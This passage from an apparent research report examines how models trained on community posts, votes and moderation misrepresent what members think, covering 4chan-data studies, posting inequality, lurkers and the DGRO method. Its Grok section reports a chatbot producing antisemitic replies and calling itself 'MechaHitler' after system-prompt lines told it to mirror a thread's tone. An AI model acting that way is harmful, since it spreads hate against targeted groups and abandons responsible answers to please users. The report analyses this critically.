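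The model card for *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026) describes an attempt to combine helpfulness with "shitposting". Its developer, SicariusSicariiStuff, reports that the model scored 35.25 for intelligence on a public benchmark, against 31.37 for a standard Llama model of the same size, and takes this as support for the more ambitious claim that 4chan data makes models more capable. The developer also celebrates the model's correct answers to two trick questions, one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. But the card does not compare the model with one trained on the same material without the 4chan posts, so something else in the training mixture could have caused the improvement.

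Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran a more controlled test with the same collection of /pol/ posts that Kilcher used. They studied pretraining, the long general training that comes before fine-tuning. Developers commonly filter out abusive text at this stage. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that this filtering makes models less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. In one of its experiments, however, a filter that removed about 9% of the data reduced measured toxic output by 18% and measured recognition by only 1%.

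Li and colleagues suspected that a model which sees little abuse never forms a distinct idea of it. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 when a concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it shares a line with one of them. In a toy model with twelve concepts and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept fell as the researchers added more examples of it. This matters because a developer who pushes a model away from an entangled concept also disturbs whatever shares its direction.

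They then trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text, adding different amounts of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total. To detoxify a model, they found the internal directions that best separated toxic from harmless text and shifted the model's activity along them as it generated text, which they call steering. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts and loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model.

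| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering applied to both, it was less toxic and had almost the same loss. The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the clean model had a toxicity score of 38.86 on the ToxiGen prompts, and the 10% model scored 27.45. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were much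 closer, at 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model.

Li and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they write that weak steering of the 10% model beats every alternative at detoxification. On RealToxicityPrompts, strong steering of the clean model gives a lower toxicity score, 13.33 against 20.09, though it raises loss more. At roughly equal loss, around 2.85, the 10% model is much less toxic on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other. The models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text overall, and no control model was given the same amount of extra text from a politer forum. The toxicity scores come from automatic software, and this kind of software can miss harmful content written in a friendly tone, such as a tweet about how to starve.

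Even so, the experiment shows that a community's discourse can inform a model that isn't meant to talk like the community. Kilcher used the posts as GPT-4chan's target, so every step of training moved the model towards writing them. Li and colleagues used the posts to teach their model what abuse looks like, but took their target from a software company's definition of toxicity.

### Grok in July 2025

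Grok replies to users who tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network. On 8 July 2025 it began producing antisemitic replies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Grok complained about Hollywood's "Jewish executives", expressed support for Adolf Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". eWeek reports that it also insulted Turkey's president, and that a Turkish court ordered restrictions on access to its content.

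xAI gave its explanation on 12 July. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. These instructions belonged to the system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before it sees anything from a user.

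xAI experimented with the prompt to find out which lines were responsible, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three that it named. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. One told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. The third read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." According to xAI, this last instruction made Grok put consistency with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, ahead of answering responsibly or refusing. The three lines together also led it to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already brought out, and sometimes to ignore its "core values" for the sake of being engaging.

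xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. That was quick compared with undoing GPT-4chan, whose likeness to /pol/ is in its parameters. A user who typed "hi" to GPT-4chan got the board's talk without asking for it, and nobody can recall the copies. Grok's imitation depended on a few sentences that xAI could delete, but for the same reason it could return overnight by accident. In May 2025, after Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change its prompts without review. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office, asks what checks the company had actually introduced, and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs.

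A model trained on a community's posts also copies different people than a model instructed to reflect the tone of a post. GPT-4chan learned from several years of posts on a whole board, so each person influenced it in proportion to how much they posted. A bot instructed to reflect the tone of a post copies whoever is in the thread, so one hateful post can set the tone of its reply. Such a bot might even do well on measures of fidelity, because it would match the tone of individual discussions, which the models tested by Wen and colleagues often failed to do. It would also match the tone of hateful discussions, including some about Jews.

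By xAI's account, Grok failed by departing from its intended behaviour. But the instruction to reflect the tone of a post seems to have worked as written, and the parts of the system that should have overridden it did not. It is unclear how much of the episode was imitation, because the other two instructions encouraged provocation whatever the user had written, and xAI doesn't say how much each instruction contributed.

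xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But the same day, Musk posted that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

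The two explanations are compatible. An instruction to match a hateful post only works on a model that can write one, and Grok presumably learned how from its training text. Gerard and colleagues similarly found that a one-line instruction made a model answer like a pro-Russian war blogger about as well as fine-tuning did. Removing the hateful text may not be the best fix for xAI, because in experiments by Li and colleagues, the model trained without 4chan posts was less abusive by default but harder to steer away from abuse.

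## Whose views does a corpus of posts carry?

Fine-tuning weights every post equally, so a member who writes twenty posts has ten times as much influence on the model as one who writes two, and members who never post have none. A model can therefore misrepresent a community even when every post in its training data is sincere.

### An example with 1,000 members

Suppose the runners' forum has 1,000 members. In a given month, 50 of them write 20 posts each, 150 write two each, and 800 only read. Some members hold view A, that runners should train through pain, and everyone who posts says what they think.

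| Members | Posts each | Total posts | Members who hold view A | Posts that express view A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 40 | 800 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 60 | 120 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| **1,000** | | **1,300** | **300** | **920** |

View A is held by 30% of members and 50% of posters, but 71% of posts express it. A perfect imitator of the forum would express it 71% of the time, although most members disagree with it.

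Unequal posting isn't enough to cause this. Let k be the number of posts a member writes, and let a be 1 for members who hold the view and 0 for everyone else. Then

share of posts = share of members + Cov(k, a) / mean(k)

where Cov(k, a), the covariance, is positive if people who hold the view post more than other members do. On this forum the average member writes 1.3 posts and the covariance is 0.53, which gives 0.30 + 0.53/1.3 = 0.71. If 30% of each group held view A, the covariance would be zero and 30% of posts would express the view, even though 50 people would still be writing most of them. The size of the distortion depends on both how unequally members post and how far the busiest ones differ from the rest.

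A developer could give every author the same total weight, such as by training on one post from each. The imitator would then express view A 50% of the time, which matches the view's share among posters but is well above its 30% share among all members. No reweighting of the posts alone can reliably do better, because lurkers wrote none of them. Based on the posts, the share among members could be anywhere from 10%, if no lurker held view A, to 90%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires other evidence, such as a survey of members or votes, which lurkers can cast.

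### How unequal is posting?

According to a rule of thumb, 90% of an online community's users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% write most of the content. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, point out that this rule lacks rigorous testing. They analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on the most-read stories at Naver News, South Korea's largest news aggregator, between 2008 and 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote about half of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. Comments were most concentrated among a few users on political stories, and this concentration also rose with a story's popularity and during presidential elections.

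The newest figures for Reddit, from *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026), cover posts and comments by 81,083 people in five subreddits over two weeks in January and February 2026. About 63% of these people contributed only once, and the top 1% wrote 13.5% of the content. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person writes everything, was 0.47 overall and 0.70 in the subreddit about consciousness.

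Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, found a steeper imbalance across the whole of Reddit in 2021. In a typical month, 20% of commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half wrote only one. The longer period probably explains part of the difference, since the gap between prolific and occasional commenters grows over time.

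Machado and colleagues also found that inequality grows with the size of a subreddit. If U people comment in a month, the number of comments is roughly

C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

By this formula, a subreddit with 100 commenters gets an average of about 2.1 comments per commenter, and one with 100,000 gets about 8.4. A small core of users writes a disproportionate share of the additional comments. The researchers could not reproduce this pattern by assigning commenters to subreddits at random, so the greater chance of finding a few very active commenters in a larger group does not fully explain it. This matters for imitation because the largest forums supply the most training data.

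All three studies count only people who wrote something. On the invented runners' forum, the Gini coefficient is 0.52 among the 200 posters and 0.90 among all 1,000 members, so leaving out lurkers can hide much of the inequality.

Surveys avoid this problem by starting with people instead of posts. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* examined the public accounts of 917 people over three months in 2021. The quarter who tweeted most produced 97% of the tweets, and the median for everyone else was zero tweets per month. On TikTok, the quarter of American adult users who posted most made 98% of the publicly accessible videos from American adults (Pew Research Center, 2024).

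### Do lurkers differ from posters?

Posters and lurkers sometimes differ sharply in their politics. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used the American National Election Studies to compare how people voted with how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, the share of posts on Twitter that came from Democratic voters was about 45 percentage points higher than the share from Republican voters. By 2024, a modest majority of posts on the platform, now called X, came from Republican voters, while its users still leaned slightly Democratic. Many Democrats kept visiting but posted much less. An imitator trained on political posts could therefore have leaned Democratic in 2020 and Republican in 2024, even though Democrats outnumbered Republicans among users in both years.

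People who rated one party much more warmly than the other also posted more about politics on both X and Facebook. Törnberg estimated the balance of posts from survey answers rather than from the posts themselves, for example by counting "multiple times per day" as 20 posts a month, so the size of the swing in that balance is uncertain, though its direction seems clear.

Kim and Noh found that frequent commenters on Naver News were significantly more likely to write hostile comments. The Pew survey of Twitter users suggests that this may be partly because frequent posters tolerate hostility more. People who tweeted at least 20 times a month were less likely than others to call the tone or civility of discussions a major problem, even though they were about twice as likely to have experienced harassment or abuse there (24% against 11%). They were also much more likely to use Twitter to express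 opinions (77% against 29%). The survey found the two groups fairly similar in most other respects, apart from age. If people who dislike a forum's tone tend to write less, an imitator learns that tone mainly from people who don't mind it.

In health communities, people who post can be more distressed than people who only read. *'I felt less alone knowing I could contribute to the forum'* studied 220 users of an infertility app, of whom 40 posted on its forum and 66 only read it. The posters had higher stress and anxiety when they joined the study, but they did not differ significantly from those who only read in education, income, ethnicity or type of diagnosis. A model that imitates this forum would probably sound more anxious than the forum's typical reader, and reweighting the posts by their writers' education or income wouldn't correct this.

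*Self-Reported Differences in Empowerment Between Lurkers and Posters in Online Patient Support Groups*, a survey of online patient groups, found that lurkers were less satisfied with their group than posters were. Lurkers came for information as much as posters did but less for company, and only 27% visited daily, compared with 64% of posters. The true difference may be larger, because lurkers who answered the survey are probably more involved than those who ignored it.

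Some lurkers have nothing to add. *Characterizing Faculty Online Learning Community Interactions Using Social Network Analysis* (2024) cites earlier research in which one of the five main reasons for not posting was that people thought staying quiet was helpful.

Others are silent because they disagree. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) asked people what they would do with opinions they wouldn't share on a subreddit under their main account. The most common answer was to read the discussion without contributing (68 participants), followed by discussing the subject offline with friends and family (34). The title refers to the theory that people who think their view is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes the view look rarer and discourages others from voicing it.

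*Silence and Noise* (2026) reports evidence for the early part of that process. Social media users who felt their opinions had less support were more likely to say nothing. When they did speak, the gap between what they said and what they privately believed was larger. The study excluded people whose public opinion was the opposite of their private one, so the gap is only in how strongly people expressed their views.

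### When posts aren't sincere

Everyone who posts on the invented forum is sincere, but many of the Reddit comments that Wen and colleagues studied were sarcastic. A model can imitate a sarcastic comment faithfully without representing what its writer believes, and a developer who reads the output for opinions may get them backwards.

People on an anonymous board may post things they don't believe to provoke a reaction, as with bait on 4chan. But anonymity can also make people more honest, so a reader can't use it to decide which posts to discount.

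Platforms also reward provocation. *Perception and misperception of social corrections* describes how social media companies sell attention to advertisers, which gives an advantage to surprising, extreme or divisive content. A runner who thinks most people could safely train a little harder may get no replies for saying so, but forty for calling rest days an excuse for cowards. If he wants replies, he will learn to write the second kind of post. The corpus will then contain an exaggerated version of his real opinion, which he would be less likely to defend in person than the moderate one.

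Readers can overestimate the feeling behind a post even when its writer isn't exaggerating on purpose. Brady (2023) asked Twitter users, soon after they tweeted, how outraged they were, then showed their tweets to other people. Brady reports that these observers inferred more outrage than the writers said they felt. In follow-up experiments, such errors about individuals also led people to overestimate how outraged the whole group was and how acceptable it considered hostility. A model that copied the tweets exactly could give its readers the same exaggerated impression of the group.

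### Misjudging what others think

Social scientists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a situation in which many members of a group dislike a norm but go along with it because they think the others support it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies the idea to machines that learn norms from what people say or do. Because members hide their objections, the community appears to accept the norm, and the machine follows a rule that many of them wish they could abandon. The paper makes this argument against both observing people and asking them about their norms, since someone afraid to object in public may also be afraid to object to a researcher.

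Suppose most members of the runners' forum privately think the jokes about injuries have gone too far. Each sees the jokes getting laughs, assumes everyone else enjoys them, and adds a laugh to avoid looking humourless. A corpus with one post from every member would misrepresent what they think of the jokes, even though nobody has lied about a belief and no small clique has dominated the thread.

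Such misjudgements are common offline too. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, 3,653 people surveyed in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views and overestimated how many were sceptical. The misperception ranged from at least 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil.

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that the norms people see on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline, and that users mistake these norms for what most people think. They warn that this increases pluralistic ignorance and also false polarization, the belief that the two sides of a dispute are further apart than they are. The paper draws together existing research from psychology, political science and cognitive science, so the strength of its argument depends on those studies.

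*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) measured the misperception directly by surveying 1,090 American adults in three studies. Participants read how earlier researchers had used software to identify severely toxic Reddit comments, defined as those the software predicted nine in ten people would find hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. They then guessed what percentage of active accounts had posted at least one such comment in 18 months. Their average guess was about 41% according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 43%), while the actual figure was 3.1%.

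Participants in the first study guessed that the accounts responsible for toxic comments had written 38% of everything on Reddit, including their harmless comments, which was close to the actual figure of 33%. Lee and colleagues conclude that people notice roughly how much content such users produce but attribute it to far too many people. An imitator's output can lead readers to the same mistake, because it reproduces the share of posts without showing how many people wrote them.

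However, part of the link between toxicity and volume is simple arithmetic. Suppose every comment, whoever wrote it, had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being severely toxic. Someone who wrote ten comments would have a 0.2% chance of being counted among the toxic accounts, and someone who wrote 5,000 would have a 63% chance. The toxic accounts would then belong mostly to prolific writers, even though their comments were no more likely to be toxic than anyone else's.

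The result also depends on how severe a comment has to be. Lee and colleagues recalculated the actual share of accounts at looser thresholds:

| Predicted share of people who would call the comment severely toxic | Accounts that posted at least one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

The average guess is too high in every row, ranging from 13 times the actual figure at the strictest threshold to 1.25 times at the loosest. Participants don't seem to have misunderstood the definition. In the second study they were good at telling which of 20 comments the software had classed as toxic, yet 177 of the 185 still overestimated the number of accounts that had written such comments. But the claim that very few people write harmful comments holds only for comments that almost everybody would condemn. By the loosest standard, a third of active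 accounts had written one.

In the third study, with 611 participants, the researchers told a random half the true figures and gave the other half a short history of Reddit. Participants generally underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content online, but those who had learned the figures did so less. They also felt better and saw less moral decline in the country, though they were no less cynical about people and no more trusting. The study asked Americans about Reddit and their fellow citizens, so it doesn't establish that members of a particular forum misjudge each other in the same way. But it suggests that reading a platform's posts is a poor way to learn what people want to see there.

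### Do active posters deserve their weight?

Someone who favours imitation could accept all this evidence and reply that active posters make the community what it is. Without its 50 regulars, the runners' forum would have almost nothing for its 800 lurkers to read. The regulars have answered the question about sore shins dozens of times, and some of them have put up with abuse for it. *"Left on read" examining social media users' lurking behavior* notes that some researchers portray lurkers as free riders, who take information from a community and give little back. Lurkers who dislike how people talk on the forum could also post their objections.

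This works as a defence of copying discourse. View A appears in 71% of the posts on the runners' forum, so an imitator that voiced it 30% of the time would misrepresent the forum. It is also reasonable to give experienced members more say about injuries than newcomers get.

But the number of posts is a crude measure of someone's contribution. Twenty insults count for as much as twenty careful answers, and posting may take no effort. Goyal and colleagues collected their Reddit figures to compare with Moltbook, a site built to resemble Reddit but populated by AI agents. In two weeks the most prolific agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments, while the most prolific person in the five subreddits wrote 216. An agent that prolific could outweigh every human member of the runners' forum. Gerard and Volkova similarly worry that people can manipulate acceptance signals by coordinating their votes or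 replies.

The charge of free riding is also disputed. *Left on read* cites other scholars who regard lurking as a legitimate way to take part that protects privacy and lets newcomers learn how a community works before they speak. Lurkers also have a stake in the forum's advice, since a runner who has never posted can still break her leg by following it.

Whether the posters deserve their weight depends partly on why the other members are silent, which the posts may not reveal. If the 800 lurkers trust the regulars and have nothing to add, the regulars may represent them reasonably well, at least on running. If many of them expect to be mocked for recommending rest, the regulars have such a large share of the posts partly because they keep other people quiet.

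## Do votes and moderation show what members value?

Lurkers who don't argue with a forum's regulars can still downvote their posts, and moderators can delete them. A developer could therefore try to improve on plain imitation by training a model on what a community accepts instead of on everything it posts. Gerard and Volkova designed a method for this, density-guided response optimization (DGRO), for communities where nobody has labelled some replies as better than others.

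### Turning accepted replies into preferences

DGRO needs a collection of replies that the community has accepted, judging by its acceptance signals. Training then takes five steps:

1. An existing language model converts every post and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For each new post, the developer finds the 150 earlier posts with the most similar embeddings and collects the accepted replies to them.
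3. Each candidate reply gets a density score, which is high if many of those accepted replies lie close to it.
4. The developer pairs up candidates and labels the one with the higher density as preferred.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs, so that it gives the preferred reply a higher probability relative to the other.

The score for a candidate x is

density(x) = (1/k) × Σ exp(−d(x, xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

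where k is the number of accepted replies collected, d is the distance between x and one of them, and σ is the bandwidth, which controls how close a reply has to be to count. A reply in the same place as x adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing.

Suppose the runners' forum has accepted only four replies to questions about sore shins, and each can be described by one number. Three replies recommending tape are at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and one recommending a doctor is at 2.0. With a bandwidth of 0.5, a candidate at 0.1 has a density of (0.98 + 1 + 0.98 + 0.00) / 4, or about 0.74. A candidate at 2.0 has a density of about 0.25, so the candidate recommending tape scores higher.

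The tape advice would still win if the doctor reply had 500 votes and the others had three each, because the formula counts every accepted reply once. A compromise at 1.0, recommending both tape and a doctor, scores about 0.19, lower than either alone. Advice unlike anything on the forum scores close to zero, even if every member would be glad to have it.

Plain fine-tuning on these four replies would at least produce the doctor's advice about a quarter of the time. DGRO trains the model to prefer tape to the doctor's advice whenever a pair contains both, so it could make this minority advice rarer than it is on the forum.

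### Does density predict votes?

Gerard and Volkova first tested the density score on an existing dataset of paired Reddit replies, in which members' votes determine the better reply of each pair. The table shows how often members preferred the reply with the higher density score, and includes a model trained on human preferences for comparison. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Subreddit | Density score | Model trained on preferences |
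|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/askbaking | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The density score beats guessing in every subreddit, though only slightly in the cooking one. The good result in the history subreddit comes from only 164 pairs. A version that compared each reply with a random selection of replies, instead of replies to similar posts, did worse in every subreddit. Accuracy tended to be higher when the votes were more lopsided, a trend that was statistically significant in four of the seven subreddits.

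But the pool of replies used to estimate density in this test included the losing replies as well as the winning ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was of everything people had posted, whether or not they had accepted it. Its success shows that typical replies tend to get more votes in these subreddits, but not that the method corrects a community's discourse where votes and posts disagree. In 28% to 43% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, members preferred the less typical reply, so the density score picked the wrong one.

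### Communities that are hard to ask

The researchers then used DGRO in eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and in Russian-language groups documenting a conflict, where no such labels exist. They worked with clinical experts on the eating-disorder data. Asking members to compare replies would raise problems of consent and could retraumatise them, while outsiders might misjudge what is appropriate. This is a good argument for the method, since people in recovery shouldn't have to rank replies to posts about bingeing so that a developer can train a chatbot.

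Judges preferred DGRO to the original model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, and to a model with community examples in its prompt in 60% to 66%. Its advantage over plain fine-tuning on the same data was much smaller, with win rates of 53.8% to 57.6% in the results table, where 50% would mean no difference. For the Reddit community, the paper's text gives 58.8% but the table gives 53.8%.

Three language models judged the replies for relevance and authenticity. Authenticity meant consistency with the community's usual tone, framing and way of interacting, so it is close to what this report calls fidelity. Three experts per community checked 200 examples in total. The experts agreed moderately with each other (0.46, where 1 is perfect), and the language models matched the experts' majority verdict 78% of the time. The paper is unclear about whether the judges compared two models' replies with each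 other or each model's reply with a real one. Either way, no members took part, so the results cannot show that members would want DGRO's replies.

Some of those replies do sound better. When a member wrote about being on the verge of a binge, the fine-tuned model kept repeating that it was sorry she felt that way. The DGRO model told her she had already made real progress and suggested that she pause and breathe.

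The method can also fail badly when none of the candidates resembles anything the community has accepted. In one case, a member argued that versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide made by compounding pharmacies were not necessarily unsafe. Of the two candidate replies, the method scored a definition of the keto diet higher than a question about the shortage of the drug.

Gerard and Volkova assume that replies a community repeatedly accepts are more likely to match its preferences, much as economists infer revealed preferences from behaviour. They don't treat acceptance as endorsement, because power within the community and the platform's design also affect which replies are accepted. Their method, DGRO, reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation, so these have to be corrected from outside, for example by filtering the data. They advise against relying on DGRO in communities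 that are small, polarized, changing quickly or governed by harmful norms. They would use it only for analysis unless there is consent, oversight and a way for people to object.

These restrictions are sensible, but they don't solve the main problem. To decide whether a community's norms are harmful, a developer needs some standard other than what the community accepts.

### What do people upvote?

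A density score mostly reflects what is typical, so a developer might do better to learn from votes. *VASTU* tests whether models can recognise a subreddit's most upvoted comments, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. It reports the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen comment from the top 5% above one from the bottom 70%, where guessing would score 0.5.

The best models, each trained on a single subreddit, reached an average of 0.74. Prompting alone reached at most 0.62, though with models that are no longer current. Ranking comments by low toxicity scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so members are not simply voting for politeness.

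Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, tried to identify the values behind upvotes on Reddit. They collected 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment and the comment it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords to explain the upvotes. Grouping similar keywords produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including a category for comments that GPT-4o labeled as not deserving their upvotes.

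Humour appeared in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Relatable comments appeared in 77 subreddits in 2016 and 75 in 2022. Most people would call humour and relatability qualities of a comment, so they are "values" in a looser sense than endorsed values. Two annotators checked a sample and judged that 77% of the values GPT-4o had named were present.

However, this part of the study looked only at highly upvoted comments. Jokes may be just as common among comments that nobody liked, in which case their prevalence would reflect what people post more than what they reward.

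Another part of the study does compare high-scoring and low-scoring comments. Goyal and colleagues used software to rate comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and combined the three ratings into one measure of prosociality. In 2016, this measure had a statistically significant relationship with votes in 59 of the 80 subreddits, and in 76.3% of those 59, more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly. In 2022, the relationship was significant in 50 subreddits and negative in 82% of them. Subreddits with a significant negative relationship made up just over half of all 80 in both years.

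Low scores on kind comments don't show that members dislike kindness. A polite thank-you may please the person who receives it without giving anyone else a reason to vote, whereas a joke can entertain everyone who reads the thread. In r/aww, which is devoted to cute animals, and r/science, prosocial comments did much better than other comments in 2016. But in many communities, rewarding a model for predicted upvotes could make it less supportive.

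GPT-4o also judged that 135 of the 16,000 comments did not deserve their votes. The most common reason was offensive or derogatory language, in 58 cases, followed by personal attacks or harassment, in 25. Developers train models like GPT-4o to avoid praising such material, so GPT-4o may have been too strict. The members who upvoted those comments evidently disagreed, at least when they voted.

### What a comment cannot show

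Goyal and colleagues compared their list of values with one based on Weld and colleagues' survey of Reddit members. Their list matched 11 of the survey's 29 subcategories. That figure overstates the gap between what members say they value and what they reward, because some subcategories concern things that comment text can't reveal, such as a community's size, technical features and moderators. Without those, the match is 11 out of 18. Goyal and colleagues argue that even the seven unmatched subcategories depend on information outside the comment, such as the subreddit's rules or who its users are.

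So the missing values are poor evidence that members vote against what they say they want, but they are still a problem for anyone training a model on votes. For example, members might like the runners' forum because it is small enough for people to recognise each other. A model that posted hundreds of replies a day could ruin it, and the developer could not have predicted this from the record of upvoted comments.

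The 11 matches are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because they don't show that a value has the same priority on both lists. Inclusivity, for example, appears on both, but GPT-4o found it in only 14 subreddits. A member who cares more about inclusivity than about jokes would find both among the extracted values, but jokes would rank far higher.

The finding about prosociality is harder to attribute to the limits of text, because software can detect politeness and support in a comment. According to Goyal and colleagues, an earlier survey found that Reddit moderators most often wanted to encourage prosociality, yet votes often favored less prosocial comments. Moderators and members may really disagree, or members may vote for jokes and still want people on the forum to treat each other kindly.

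Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, compared Reddit text with surveys. They trained software to detect ten basic values, such as tradition, security and benevolence, in posts and comments with at least ten upvotes. Tradition tended to be more prominent in the subreddits of American states that scored as more conservative (correlation of 0.55) or more religious (0.63) in surveys. Across 32 countries, there was almost no correlation between the values detected on Reddit and those measured by questionnaires (average of −0.03).

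The software measured how often people discussed tradition, whether for or against, so its success with American states is less impressive than it seems. By the same method, tradition was prominent in both r/atheism and r/religion. The failure across countries doesn't prove that members' posts misrepresent their values, because the people who answered the questionnaires were probably not the people who wrote the posts. Reddit users may differ from their compatriots, and people may react to each other online in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey a subreddit's members and compare their answers with what they write and upvote. Borenstein and colleagues advise against using text as a direct stand-in for people's values without closer study.

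### Who decides what stays?

On Reddit, communities make their own rules and moderators enforce them, while members' votes affect how visible a post is, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Moderators remove posts on behalf of the community, but members rarely choose their moderators, so removals may not show what members value any better than votes do. *To Act or React* (2019) reports that existing moderators typically pick new ones from within the community.

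Some evidence suggests that moderators apply the rules as written. In *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), a researcher reviewed 48 removals from throwaway accounts and 48 from identified ones, and concluded that the removed posts and comments had broken Reddit's policy or the subreddit's rules. Removals therefore seem to be a fair guide to the rules, but the audit was small and does not show that members want those rules.

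Moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases that moderators disputed before reaching a decision, and describes such disputes as a way for communities to set precedents and reshape their norms. A developer who sees only that a post stayed up cannot tell whether the moderators all approved of it, disagreed about it or never noticed it.

Some Reddit users accuse moderators of deleting criticism of the moderators themselves, which would make removals an even worse record of what members think. In a sample analysed in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), the average community removed 102 posts or comments that didn't mention moderators for every one that did. This suggests that few removals are of such criticism, but if members rarely mention moderators, even those few could be a large share of it.

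Removing comments also affects what votes appear to show. Goyal and colleagues found that personal stories were not among the qualities rewarded in r/science and r/legaladvice, whose rules forbid them. Members may have come to agree with the rule. But the researchers excluded comments that moderators had removed, so members may also have liked stories that were missing from the dataset.

On the runners' forum, moderators who strictly enforced the ban on medical advice would delete the reply about tape and the warning about a stress fracture. The joke about entry fees would stay up and have the most votes, so a model trained on accepted replies would learn to make that joke.

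### Written rules and unwritten norms

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, studied explicit and implicit norms in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They took the explicit norms from the subreddits' 42 written rules. To find implicit norms, they selected 50 posts whose comments had very different scores, and experts compared the highest-scoring comment on each post with the lowest. They also drew norms from 61 earlier articles about support in online health communities.

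Votes in these subreddits seem to have rewarded many comments that members would probably endorse. High-scoring comments were typically hopeful and nonjudgemental, and many came from people who had been through the same thing. Low-scoring ones included advice to quit opioids abruptly and comments that stigmatised medication for addiction. The sample was small and deliberately limited to extreme cases, but it counts against the idea that upvotes only reward jokes.

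The researchers then had GPT-4 answer posts from these subreddits, giving it each subreddit's name and description. Another language model judged whether the answers followed each norm. The table shows some of the results.

| Norm | Where the researchers found it | GPT-4 answers that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't advertise | Written rules | 98.8% |
| Respect anonymity | Written rules, earlier research | 94.4% |
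| Don't prescribe doses or treatments | Written rules, scored comments | 65.0% |
| Use the community's own terms | Scored comments, earlier research | 80.4% |
| Validate the person's experience | Scored comments, earlier research | 75.0% |
| Share lived experience | Scored comments, earlier research | 30.0% |
| Cite sources | Scored comments, earlier research | 5.1% |

Mittal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 followed several of the written rules well because those rules were probably in its training data, and they recommend writing down more of the implicit norms. This may help, but GPT-4 could easily follow the written rule against advertising because it had nothing to sell, and it broke the written rule against prescribing in 35% of its answers.

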